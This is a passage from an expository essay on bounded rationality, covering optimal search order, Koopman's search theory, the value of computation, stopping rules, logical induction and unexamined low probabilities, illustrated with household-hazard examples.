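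The proof compares two neighbouring checks, $i$ and $j$, which take $c_i$ and $c_j$ units of computation. If the first check succeeds, the second is unnecessary, so doing $i$ first saves $p_i c_j$ on average, while doing $j$ first saves $p_j c_i$. So $i$ should come first whenever $p_i/c_i$ is greater than $p_j/c_j$. Any order that breaks this rule must contain two neighbours the wrong way round, and swapping them reduces the expected computation.

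A quick check can therefore move up the order. If it takes only five seconds to feel whether the charger is hot, the charger scores 0.12 per minute, compared with 0.09 for the cooking, and should come second. A check of the wire would have to take less than a tenth of a second to move ahead of the cooking. Speed can make up for a fairly low credence, but probably not for one as low as 0.0001.

When a check can miss the cause, the searcher scores each hypothesis by multiplying its credence by the chance that a look would find the cause if it is there, then dividing by the time the look takes. The searcher checks the hypothesis with the highest score, and after each failure updates the credences and scores them again. Suppose every look takes one minute and has an even chance of spotting the cause if it is there. Each failed look at the heater then halves its score relative to the cooking's.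 For the first four looks, the heater's scores are proportional to 0.90, 0.45, 0.225 and 0.1125, all above the cooking's 0.09, so the householder should look at the heater four times before looking at the cooking.

Assaf and Zamir's *Optimal Sequential Search* (1985) traces this result to David Blackwell and calls the best place to look the "most inviting" box. It shows that the rule still holds for a single hidden object when the searcher is unsure of the probabilities. With several objects to find, the best strategy can be very different, so a householder who suspected two faults at once could not rely on the simple order.

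The order also changes if some checks have to come before others, because an unlikely hypothesis can be worth checking early if it gives access to a likelier one. Kadane and Simon characterize the search that takes the least work under any set of such constraints. Suppose the heater stands behind the desk where the charger is plugged in, so that the householder has to check the charger first, and every check takes a minute. The charger alone has only about a ninth of the cooking's score, but the charger and the heater together have a probability of 0.91 and take two minutes to check, which gives 0.455 per minute. The householder should therefore check both before considering the cooking.

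Unequal rewards cause a different kind of failure. In *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (Ross, 1969), the searcher can give up, and each box has its own reward. Under the best strategy, the searcher either opens a box with the highest score next or never opens any such box. For example, a box is not worth opening if its prize is worth less than the cost of opening it, even if the prize is very likely to be there. When the rewards are equal, the searcher should either open a box with the highest score or stop.

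### When more thought finds less

Many questions can't be settled in a single pass. The householder can think about the heater, miss the important clue, and notice it when thinking it through again. With each further minute, the householder is less likely to find anything new, and may have to stop before finding the answer. The natural goal is then to maximize the chance of finding the answer in a fixed amount of thinking time.

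The US Navy faced this problem during the Second World War, when it had a limited number of ships and aircraft to search for submarines. According to *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986), search theory began with the work of Bernard Koopman and colleagues in the Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group. Koopman first wrote up the results in a confidential report, then published a reworked version (Koopman, 1957). Searchers later used the theory to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and for the submarine *Scorpion* in 1968, and the US Coast Guard used it to plan rescues.

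Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives Koopman's formula for diminishing returns. A ship travels a distance $L$ through an area $A$ and can detect a target within a strip of width $W$. If the ship wanders at random and its path is divided into $N$ short pieces, each piece has a chance of about $WL/(NA)$ of finding the target. The chance that every piece misses is $(1 - WL/(NA))^N$, which approaches $e^{-WL/A}$ as the pieces get shorter. The chance of finding the target is therefore $1 - e^{-WL/A}$, which never reaches 1 because the ship keeps crossing water it has already searched. Engler calls the random path a conservative but realistic assumption, since navigational errors make even a careful search partly random.

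Applying this to thinking is an inference, but people do go over the same considerations repeatedly. Let one unit of thought about a true explanation have a 63% chance of confirming it, which is $1 - e^{-1}$. A second unit has a 63% chance of succeeding if the first failed, and so on. If $z_i$ is the amount of thought given to explanation $i$, and $v_i$ is the value of finding it if it is true, the householder should maximize

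$$\sum_i p_i v_i \left(1 - e^{-z_i}\right)$$

subject to the budget. The return on a little more thought about $i$ is $p_i v_i e^{-z_i}$. Hong (2023), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, explains the solution in terms of this rate of return. The searcher starts by accepting only the highest rate on offer, and gradually accepts lower ones. Each place gets effort until its rate falls to the current minimum, $\lambda$, and the process ends when the budget runs out. In the householder's case,

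$$z_i = \max\left(0,\; \ln \frac{p_i v_i}{\lambda}\right)$$

An explanation gets none of the budget if its return is below $\lambda$ before any thought has gone into it. The table shows the results for several budgets, with equal values except in the last row.

| Budget | Heater | Cooking | Charger | Wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 units | 3.65 | 1.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 units | 5.60 | 3.30 | 1.09 | 0 |
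| 25 units | 10.23 | 7.93 | 5.72 | 1.12 |
| 5 units, finding the wire worth 10,000 times as much | 2.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.50 |

If finding the cause is all that matters, the best plan starts spending thought on the cooking when the budget passes 2.3 units, on the charger at 6.7 and on the wire only at about 20.5. With five units, this plan ignores the wire and gives the householder a 94.3% chance of finding the cause, compared with 92.3% for proportional shares, 89.4% for spending everything on the heater and 71.3% for equal shares.

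The amount of thought each explanation gets depends on the logarithm of its credence. Once two explanations are both getting some thought, the likelier one therefore gets a fixed amount more, whatever the budget. The heater is ten times as likely as the cooking, so it gets $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, more units of thought whether the budget is 5 or 25. For the same reason, in the earlier example of two rival research projects, the likelier theory kept a lead of two researchers however large the community grew.

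A search at sea spreads out in a similar way. Richardson considers a lost object that is most likely to be near a central point, with probabilities that follow a bell curve in every direction. All the effort should go into a disk around that point, and the disk's area grows with the square root of the effort available. Doubling the area therefore takes four times as much searching, and most of the extra effort goes back over the area already searched.

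High stakes can justify checking a cause that would otherwise be ignored. Missing a fire inside a wall is far worse than missing a dusty heater. If finding the wire is worth 10,000 times as much as finding any other cause, the wire's credence multiplied by its value is 1, slightly more than the heater's 0.90. Half of the five units should then go to the wire, which gives a 92% chance of finding it if it is there. As a result, the householder's overall chance of finding the actual cause falls from 94.3% to 82.7%.

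Koopman's formula depends on returns that diminish from the start. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) accepts this assumption as fairly realistic for many military searches but sees definite drawbacks elsewhere, and he extends the theory to other patterns of returns. Engler mentions prospecting and oil exploration as examples. Thinking often starts slowly too. If the householder has to get out of bed and remember how the room is wired, the first unit of thought on any explanation may achieve nothing. In that case, splitting five units between the heater and the cooking gives at most an 86.3% chance of success, while using all five on the heater gives 88.4%. The time or effort needed to switch from one place to another causes similar trouble, and in 1986 Richardson described search problems that account for it exactly as still intractable.

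### Finding the cause or naming it

A small change in the goal can make it best not to investigate the most likely explanation. Suppose the householder has to name the cause when time runs out, and a correct guess counts as a success. Search theorists call this a "whereabouts" search. Richardson reports that Joseph Kadane studied such searches and found that, in many cases of interest, the best plan is to leave out the most probable location, search the others as efficiently as possible, and guess the omitted one if nothing turns up.

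With five units, the householder should give 3.60 to the cooking, 1.40 to the charger and nothing to the heater or the wire. If neither the cooking nor the charger is confirmed, the householder blames the heater. This plan gives the right answer 99.5% of the time, compared with 96.7% for following the earlier plan and then guessing. The heater's share of the thinking falls from 73% to zero, although its credence and the budget are unchanged.

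The result fits the earlier distinction between thinking about whether a hypothesis is true and thinking about what follows from it. A householder who will blame the heater by default gains nothing from confirming it, because thought is useful only where it could change the answer. But if the householder needs proof that the heater is to blame, perhaps to get back to sleep, then the search for confirmation is the right model and the heater should get most of the effort.

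### Credences that change during the search

Each of these plans is best only by the householder's own credences. If the wire is the true cause, Koopman's plan with five units and equal values has no chance of finding it. More generally, Hong proves that under mild conditions, for any starting probabilities there are others that would have given a better chance of finding the target at every moment. The theorem is of limited use to the searcher, because the better probabilities are those that put more weight on the target's true location, which the searcher doesn't know. A credence that is too low delays the discovery under the proportional and square-root rules, but it can prevent the discovery under Koopman's rule with a small budget.

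But a failed search is also evidence. Suppose the householder spends the five units on the heater and the cooking and finds nothing. The credences in these two explanations should fall to 41% each, and the credence in the charger should rise from about 1% to 17%. The credence in the wire should rise from 0.01% to 0.18%, almost 18 times what it was, even though the householder hasn't thought about the wire.

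Koopman's rule already allows for this. Engler notes that, for two regions, Koopman showed that a searcher who fails and then receives more effort ends up putting the same total into each region as one who had the larger budget from the start. The same holds here. When the values are equal, the return on further thought about an explanation is proportional to its updated credence, so the householder always works on the explanation that is currently most probable. The householder first thinks about the wire after about 20.5 units, when the credence in it has reached one quarter.

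## Deciding when to stop thinking

The householder who smelled burning had five units of thought, and Koopman's rule gave a way to divide them. In real life the amount isn't fixed in advance, so someone lying awake has to decide how long to think as well as what to think about.

Stopping can be justified only if further thinking isn't free. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the Bayesian lore that a rational agent never turns down free information, because the information can't leave the agent worse off. Apparent exceptions turn out to involve information that wasn't really free.

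### Counting the cost

The statistician I. J. Good distinguished two standards of rationality. Type I, the standard of the ideal agent, ignores the resources that thinking uses. In 1971 he defined Type II as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", which Russell and Subramanian quote in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). *Selecting Computations*, by Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), traces the underlying idea to 1968. That year Good, who had chess programs in mind, and J. E. Matheson independently proposed choosing computations by how much they were expected to improve a decision.

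Horvitz, in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), separates the value of reasoning into the benefit of knowing more about the problem and the drawbacks of the reasoning itself, such as delay. In Horvitz's example, a computer in an intensive-care unit is estimating the probability that a patient has a certain condition. The estimate becomes more precise with time, but the patient is gasping for breath meanwhile. Horvitz multiplies the benefit by a factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes. The computer should stop when the product peaks.

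Horvitz draws curves but gives no figures, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that after $t$ minutes the benefit is $1 - e^{-t}$ and the discount factor is $e^{-kt}$. Their product is greatest at $t = \ln\frac{1+k}{k}$. With $k = 0.1$, the computer should stop after 2.4 minutes. If the patient suddenly deteriorates and $k$ rises to 1, it should stop after 42 seconds. Urgency can also change which method is best, because a crude method that improves quickly at first may beat a slower one that would end up more precise.

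This calculation requires a forecast of the whole course of the reasoning. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, worked at a finer scale and estimated the value of each step of a search. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, set out the general definition that grew out of this work. In symbols, the value of a computation $c$ is

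$$\mathrm{VOC}(c, b) = E\left[\,U(b_{\text{end}}) - C\,\right] - U(b)$$

Here $b$ is what the agent believes now, and $U(b)$ is the expected utility of the best act given those beliefs. The agent performs $c$ and then goes on thinking for as long as that is worthwhile. When it stops, its beliefs are $b_{\text{end}}$, and $C$ is the total utility lost to thinking, including $c$. The expectation $E$ averages over the results that the thinking might produce. The agent should perform the computation with the highest value, or act at once if none has a positive value.

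Take the smouldering wire, which had a credence of 1 in 10,000. Suppose a fire in the wall would cost £1 million, and a check has an even chance of revealing the fire in time if there is one. The check is then worth up to

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{2} \times £1{,}000{,}000 = £50$$

It would be worth the full £50 only if it never raised a false alarm and dealing with a fire cost nothing.

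### Five steps that seem worthless

Suppose the check is to try to recall five clues, one at a time, such as a flickering lamp or a warm socket. Each attempt takes £2 worth of effort. If the wire is smouldering, each clue independently turns up 87% of the time, so all five turn up about half the time. If the wire is sound, each clue still turns up half the time for harmless reasons. Opening the wall in the middle of the night costs £1,000, so it is worth doing only if the credence that the wire is smouldering is above 1 in 1,000.

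The table shows how matters stand as the clues turn up. Its last two columns leave out the cost of thinking.

| Clues found | Credence in the wire, per 10,000 | Expected loss if the wall stays shut | Worth of the next step alone | Worth of the next step with the rest of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | £100 | £0 | £19 |
| 1 | 1.7 | £174 | £0 | £37 |
| 2 | 3.0 | £303 | £0 | £75 |
| 3 | 5.3 | £528 | £0 | £150 |
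| 4 | 9.2 | £918 | £299 | £299 |
| 5 | 16.0 | £1,598 | – | – |

The full value of a computation is hard to work out, so a common shortcut is to judge each computation as if it were the last:

$$\mathrm{VOC}_1(c, b) = E\left[\,U(b')\,\right] - U(b) - \text{cost}(c)$$

where $b'$ is what the agent believes after that single step. A householder who uses the shortcut sees that the first clue could raise the credence only to 1.7 in 10,000. The wall would stay shut either way, so the step gains nothing and costs £2. The householder goes back to sleep.

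Yet the check as a whole is worth £18.70, which is the original £50 minus about £31 for opening walls, nearly always for nothing. It costs only £3.88 on average, because the householder can stop at the first missing clue. A householder who takes the shortcut therefore gives up a net gain of nearly £15, and never reaches the fifth step, which they would value at £299 after finding four clues.

Hay and colleagues note that one-step reasoning tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. They also prove that the one-step rule never continues when the best possible rule would stop.

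Economists know a more general version of the problem. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* describes a 1984 result by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz, who showed under fairly broad assumptions that the first tiny amount of information has no marginal value. If the information is useful at all, its returns must therefore increase over some range. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) explains that a weak signal will not change the choice of anyone who wasn't already indifferent. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, adds that the result depends on how information is measured, and that one natural measure gives diminishing returns throughout. This doesn't help the householder much, because the clues come in pieces of a fixed size.

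When the returns to thinking about a question increase at first, dividing time among many questions can waste all of it. In *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, Frazier and Powell study how to find the best of several alternatives with a limited budget for measurement. They show that when many alternatives look identical, it is often better to ignore some than to measure them all equally. The same presumably holds for thinking about improbable disasters. Ten minutes may be enough to reach a conclusion about one of six disasters, but too little to be useful if divided among all six.

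### Why improbable disasters suffer most

If the credence in a possibility is already near the point where the decision would change, one clue is enough to change it. A less probable disaster requires a longer chain of steps that each seem worthless. If the householder's credence in the wire had started at 1 in 1,500, a single clue would have justified opening the wall, and one-step reasoning would have worked. Starting at 1 in 10,000, it takes five clues, and at 1 in 100,000 it takes nine.

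Higher stakes shorten the chain of clues. At a credence of 1 in 100,000, a fire that would cause a £10 million loss has an expected loss of £100, so the chain again needs five clues. Its length depends on how far the cost of the precaution exceeds the expected loss. One-step reasoning therefore does the most harm where precautions are expensive and the case for them has to build up gradually.

Stopping early favours whatever the agent was already going to do. With most improbable disasters that means doing nothing, but it can also mean taking a precaution. Callaway and colleagues describe an emergency manager who must decide whether to evacuate cities before a tornado. For each city, the credence in serious damage is 10%, evacuating costs 1 unit, and failing to evacuate a city that the tornado seriously damages costs 20. Without any simulations the manager should evacuate, since the expected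 loss from staying is 2. One reassuring simulation would lower the credence to 5% and the expected loss to exactly 1, the same as the cost of evacuating, so running only one gains nothing. Two reassuring simulations would lower the expected loss to 0.67, and planning to run two saves 0.285 units on average. A manager who looks only one step ahead runs neither and evacuates the city.

### The price of looking further ahead

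Looking ahead through all possible sequences of thought solves the problem in principle, but the number of sequences grows very quickly. Callaway and colleagues tested planning problems in which an agent could pay to uncover rewards on a branching tree. To the agent, each reward is unknown, good or bad, so a tree with 15 rewards has about 14 million possible states of knowledge, and the next size up, with 31 rewards, has about 600 trillion. The researchers computed the best strategy for the smaller tree, but doing so for larger ones would have taken well over six hours.

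Hay and colleagues propose a compromise, the "blinkered" policy, which involves planning any number of steps ahead but only for computations about one option at a time. That would be enough for the householder, because all five clues concern opening the wall. For the simple choices they study, the work needed to calculate the policy grows with the inverse square of the penalty for each step, so halving the penalty quadruples the work. Planning ahead therefore takes the most work when the penalty is small and there is the most thinking to plan.

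An upper limit on the number of steps is much quicker to calculate. Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. Perfect information about the wire would save the householder £99.90 on average. At £2 a step, the best policy would therefore take no more than 50 steps on average.

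That limit applies to the average, so a sensible agent can still use more computation on a particular decision than the decision was worth. Suppose an agent can simulate an option that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and must choose between it and an option that succeeds half the time. The simulated successes and failures may keep cancelling out, leaving the agent as uncertain as when it started. Each time, it can be right to continue, because the computation already used can't be recovered.

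The one-step shortcut still works well in some fields. Russell and Wefald's Othello program used it to beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions, even though they call its assumption "untenable in general". A program can lose a little value on many moves and still win, whereas stopping too early just once can cost £1 million if there is a fire in the wall.

### How far a credence would move

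More thought can change one credence and not another, even when the two are equal. For example, one half is a sensible credence both that a fair coin tossed tomorrow will land heads and that the quadrillionth digit of π is odd. No amount of thought today should change the credence about the coin, but computing the digit would change the credence about π to 0 or 1. The less an agent expects further thought to change a credence, the more resilient that credence is.

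Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends reporting a credence together with its resilience. For example, someone could give a best guess of 0.37 and add that an hour's thought would probably raise or lower it by a factor of two. Saying "roughly 0.4" instead would lose information. Resilience also helps someone decide when to stop thinking, because further thought is pointless once a credence is fully resilient.

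The typical change in a credence can be misleading when the credence is very small. If the householder went through the five clues, the first would be missing about half the time, and the credence would fall from 1 to 0.26 in 10,000. About 3% of the time, all five clues would turn up and the credence would rise to 16 in 10,000. On average the credence would move by only about 1 in 10,000, and it would most likely fall. But the check is worth doing only because of the 3% of cases where all five clues turn up. For an improbable disaster, a more useful measure of resilience is therefore the chance that further thought would move the credence enough to change the decision.

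Some people express uncertainty about a credence by giving a range, called an imprecise credence. On one view, an agent could narrow the range by thinking more, but the extra precision isn't worth the effort, so the width of the range is a decision about how much to compute. Others hold that the evidence sometimes fails to support any single number, so a range would remain after unlimited thought. A bounded agent usually can't tell whether more thought would lead it to a single number, because it will stop long before it has done all the thinking that could help.

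The first view is attractive for everyday purposes, but it relies on judging well what effort is worth. Suppose the householder puts the probability of the wire between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 2,000. Narrowing this range may be worthwhile even though the wall should stay shut at every probability in it, because two clues would be enough to raise the top of the range past 1 in 1,000, which could change the decision. Leaving a credence vague because no single refinement matters repeats the one-step mistake.

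### Deciding how long to decide

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of deciding how much to save for retirement. Before choosing an amount, a person could choose a way of deliberating about it, and before that, a way of choosing how to deliberate. Each level seems to improve on the one below, and no level is obviously the last. Savage suspected that accounting for the effort of thinking would lead to paradox, and this regress makes his suspicion look reasonable. Lin observes in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that people do stop in daily life, but it is hard to explain what makes stopping rational.

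Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, replies by continuing the regress beyond every finite level. This produces a model of how the agent perceives all its options, including every way of refining its perceptions, in which the agent must choose the option it perceives as best. Economists can therefore describe a limited agent as choosing optimally without contradicting themselves. Thorstad doubts that such models have much to do with the problems that limited agents face, because the effort of solving each level rises quickly while the benefits soon shrink. That seems right, and Lipman's result does not help the householder decide when to stop thinking.

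A more practical reply is to do most of the higher-level thinking in advance. Callaway and colleagues trained a program to estimate the value of a computation from quantities that are easier to calculate. The one-step value of information is a lower bound and the value of perfect information is an upper bound, and the program learns from simulated decisions how to weight them against the resources that thinking uses. In a test of when to stop gathering evidence for a yes-or-no prediction, the learned rule scored 20.3% higher on average than the one-step rule and never more than 5.19% below the best possible rule. In the tornado problem, choosing the next simulation took one to three thousandths of a second, while each simulation took at least 15 minutes.

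A learned rule of this kind could get the householder to take the first step. If it gave a weight of only 5% to the £99.90 value of perfect information, the first step would be valued at about £5, more than its £2 cost. But the value of perfect information is the same whether or not a particular check could reveal anything, so following the rule might also lead to useless checks. The rule would need to be trained on problems similar to those it will be used on.

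Rare disasters make such training difficult. Callaway and colleagues scored each simulated decision by its expected value under the agent's beliefs, so a disaster could affect the score without occurring. An agent that learned only from what actually happened would rarely meet one, and might learn to quit early, as human searchers do when they seldom find anything. (Language models that adjust how long they reason come up later.)

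Russell and Subramanian change what the agent has to optimize. A type II agent must find the best deliberation for each decision, and finding it may take longer than the decision itself. They propose instead that a designer look for the best program that a given machine can run:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \underset{l \in \mathcal{L}_M}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $V$ is a program's expected performance across the situations $\mathbf{E}$ it may face. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program maximizes $V$ over $\mathcal{L}_M$. Each decision to stop thinking needs no separate justification, because $V$ already accounts for the time the program uses.

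In one example, a machine has three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the machine has exactly ten seconds, it should run the slowest procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in those ten seconds, the slowest procedure is worth 0.21 on average, because it has only a 30% chance of finishing in time. The five-second procedure is worth more, at 0.25.

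Bounded optimality is achievable by definition, since some program must be the best that the machine can run. Finding that program is hard. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory could hold any of $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ programs, and Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet name the best one for chess. The designer also has to assign probabilities to the situations in $\mathbf{E}$. If the designer gives a disaster far too low a probability, the program that seems best may never check for it.

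Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, also treat the agent as choosing an algorithm, and they deduct the algorithm's running time or other complexity from its payoff. In one example, an agent wins $1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. Many people would pass on all but the easy numbers. The agent does not know in advance how long an algorithm will take or whether its answer will be right, so in the model it has credences about both, even when mathematics already determines them.

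Their approach can also assign value to steps that don't change any belief about the question. Suppose a secret number is locked in a safe whose combination is 40 binary digits long. Learning the first 20 digits doesn't change an agent's credences about the secret, so a standard calculation gives those digits a value of zero. But at one attempt per second, knowing them cuts the time needed to try every possible combination from about 35,000 years to 12 days. The first clues about the wire are valuable for a similar reason, because they make it feasible to reach a different decision.

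Halpern and colleagues show that an agent that loses some utility for each piece of evidence it processes will at some point stop and ignore the rest. Two such agents with slightly different starting beliefs can be given the same evidence in the same order and reach opposite conclusions, because one stops before the evidence starts to favor the other conclusion. An agent that starts out nearly certain that a situation is safe may therefore never reach the evidence of danger, even though stopping was reasonable given the utility it would have lost by continuing.

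Thorstad argues that whether someone deliberated sensibly and whether the resulting act or belief is sensible are separate questions. Many theorists instead judge an act or belief by the deliberation that produced it, so that whatever results from a sensible stopping rule counts as sensible. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Accepting quick answers may be a reasonable policy, since checking every one would take too much effort, but this answer is still wrong. Similarly, the tenant with the winter headaches may have been right to stop before thinking about the boiler, even though the resulting credence was far too low.

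## Separating examined low probabilities from unexamined ones

The tenant with the winter headaches assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a leaking boiler, but you can't tell from that number that the tenant has never thought about the boiler. A probability is examined if the agent reached it by investigating the possibility, and unexamined if the agent assigned it by default. An examined and an unexamined probability can be equal and still call for different amounts of further thought.

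Suppose a landlord owns one boiler of an old model and one of a new model, and gives each a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of leaking this winter. For the old model, the figure comes from a million inspections that found 100 leaks. Hardly anyone has tested the new model. The landlord thinks there is a 99% chance that its design is sound, in which case one boiler in a million leaks, and a 1% chance that it has a faulty seal, in which case one in 100 does:

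$$0.99 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{100} \approx \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

Say a leak would do £1 million of harm, and replacing a boiler with a perfectly safe one costs £1,000. The expected loss from each boiler is about £100, so the landlord should keep both. But an engineer could check whether the new model has the faulty seal. There is a 1% chance that it does, in which case the expected loss would be £10,000 and replacing the boiler would save £9,000, so the check is worth £90. Studying the old model's leak rate further is worth almost nothing, because the estimate would almost certainly stay near 1 in 10,000.

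The landlord should also update the two credences differently after hearing of a leak elsewhere. If another boiler of the old model leaks, the landlord's credence should hardly change, but if one of the new model leaks, the credence in a faulty seal should jump from 1% to 99%, and the chance of a leak in the landlord's own boiler should rise to about 1 in 100. A landlord who has written down only "1 in 10,000" for each model can't tell which update is right.

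### Beliefs not yet worked out

The landlord needs new information from the engineer, while the tenant already has the relevant information and only needs to think about it. The standard rules of probability treat the tenant's situation as impossible. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) relaxes the rules to address Savage's problem of the remote digit of π. The usual argument for the rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but a bookmaker may need to know a logical fact that the bettor doesn't know to construct that set. In Hacking's version, a person's credences have to fit together only as far as that person knows which possibilities conflict.

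This permits the tenant's 1 in 1,000, but it would also permit one half or 1 in a million. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) likewise object that relaxations in general leave open what credence to have in a connection that one suspects but has not proved. As a partial answer, they imagine a market in sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. Traders buy and sell shares while a slow process of deduction publishes theorems.

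A trader exploits the market if its possible net worth, across all outcomes not yet ruled out, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day and risk only the money spent before the proof appeared. After that, each new share would earn a certain profit of 50 cents. A market is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit it with a strategy whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

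Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can run such a market. Each day, one part of their algorithm combines a growing list of traders into a single large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. Another part searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, whatever the truth turns out to be, so its total gains can never exceed a dollar. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

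Many good properties follow. The price of every sentence settles down in the long run, and the final prices obey the rules of probability. The market also learns patterns before anyone can prove the individual cases. If an efficient program can write out a list of theorems $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$, then

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P_n(\phi_n) = 1$$

where $P_n(\phi_n)$ is the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$. This holds even if proving the $n$th theorem takes vastly longer than $n$ days. And if the remote digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the market learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%.

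These guarantees barely constrain the price of any one sentence today. A logical inductor still meets the criterion if every price is changed on any finite number of days, so the criterion allows any price for a particular sentence on a given day. Waiting for a known length of time doesn't help either, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable rule can determine, for every provable sentence, how long its price will take to get close to $1 and stay there. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) promise good learning from experience "given enough time to think", but a bounded agent usually can't tell whether it has had enough.

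The algorithm even assigns a probability of zero to sentences it hasn't examined. Each day it lists prices for finitely many sentences, and every other sentence gets a price of zero. A zero can therefore mean either that deduction has refuted the sentence or that the algorithm hasn't processed it yet. In the long run, a sentence that the theory cannot refute ends up with a price above zero, but until then the price doesn't distinguish the two cases. Users also can't direct the algorithm to a sentence that matters for a decision, because it has no mechanism for choosing which sentences to work on.

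It may make more sense to judge the method that produced a credence than the credence itself. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, points out that the best output for a single mathematical question is the true answer, which a program could simply contain. Uncertainty makes sense only across a class of questions, where we can compare methods by their accuracy and how much computation they take. If so, how far to trust a credence of 1 in 10,000 depends on how well the method that produced it has done on similar questions.

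### Credences that depend on what comes to mind

Logical induction describes a reasoner whose beliefs improve over many days, but the tenant's problem is that beliefs on a single evening depend on what the tenant happens to be thinking about. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) models this with a person trying to complete a six-letter English word ending in "MT". The person can spell "dreamt" and would say yes if asked whether it ends in those letters, but can't think of it while looking at the blanks.

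Elga and Rayo represent such a person by an "access table", which gives a separate set of credences for each condition in which the person might have to choose. Applied to the tenant, part of the table might look like this:

| What the tenant has in mind | Credence in a leak |
|---|---|
| Sleep, coffee and screens | 1 in 1,000 |
| The boiler, the flatmate's headaches and the weekends away | 1 in 20 |

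There is a good reason to use several sets of credences. A competent person should respect obvious implications, so they should never give "it is sunny and windy" a higher credence than "it is sunny". But a long proof consists of obvious steps. If one set of credences respects every step, the credence can never fall from one step to the next, so the conclusion must be at least as credible as the premises, however hard the proof was to find. With several sets, a person can respect each step while thinking about it and still not see that the conclusion follows from the premises.

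On this view, thinking consists of bringing things to mind, each of which makes more information available from then on. In one example, Sherlock Holmes's enemy Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a long, complicated sentence is true. The sentence contradicts itself, but at first glance Watson thinks it has a fair chance of being true, so a snap decision would lose him the £5. Instead he considers its parts one by one and ends up giving it a probability of zero.

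Watson also has to choose which part to consider next. Elga and Rayo say Watson should make this decision like any other, by maximizing expected utility according to the credences available at that moment. This works for Watson, who expects to learn something from a part not yet considered, but it could easily fail for the tenant. With £1,000 of harm at stake, ten minutes' thought about the boiler is worth only £1 by the credence in the first row, but £50 by the credence in the second. Applying the model to the tenant is an inference, but it suggests that an agent can stay in the tenant's loop even when it chooses what to think about by maximizing expected utility.

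### Possibilities nobody has formulated

A tenant who had never heard of carbon monoxide would be even worse off, because they would have no credence in a carbon monoxide leak to revise. An ideal agent avoids this problem because it has a credence in every possible hypothesis from the start. Real inquirers have to invent their hypotheses, and facts they already knew can strongly support a new one. Garrabrant and colleagues give the standard example of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had long known that it shifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain, and this became strong evidence for general relativity when Einstein developed it. Logical induction explains little about how to invent such a theory, because its algorithm finds patterns by going through every efficient method of detecting them.

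One can at least reserve some probability for explanations one has not thought of by including a catch-all hypothesis, the claim that the truth is something not on the list. The householder's credences in the four explanations of the burning smell added up to 1. Suppose the householder now sets aside 1% for "something else" and scales the other credences down so that the total stays 1.

If the householder follows Koopman's rule, spends five units of thought on the four listed explanations and finds nothing, the credence in "something else" should rise from 1% to 15%. After ten units it should reach 50%, while the credence in the wire is still only 0.5%. At that point the householder should probably try to think of a fifth explanation instead of going over the first four again. Without the catch-all, the credences in those four would still add up to 1 after any number of failures.

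The calculation is possible because thinking about the listed explanations is certain to find nothing if the cause is something else. Other evidence is harder to handle. If the householder hears a faint crackle, the credence in the wire should rise, but by how much depends partly on how likely a crackle would be if the cause were something else. Nobody can say how likely that is without knowing what the missing explanations are. An agent can therefore use the catch-all to recognize that its list is probably incomplete, but unlike a real hypothesis, the catch-all gives no likelihood for evidence such as the crackle.

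### When a search finds nothing

An agent that looks for something and doesn't find it should lower its credence, by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let $p$ be the credence before the search, and let $d$ be the detection rate, which is the chance that the search would find the thing if it were there. The search can come up empty in two ways. The thing may be there and the search may miss it, which has probability $p(1-d)$, or it may not be there at all, which has probability $1-p$. These add up to $1-pd$, so the new credence is

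$$p' = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

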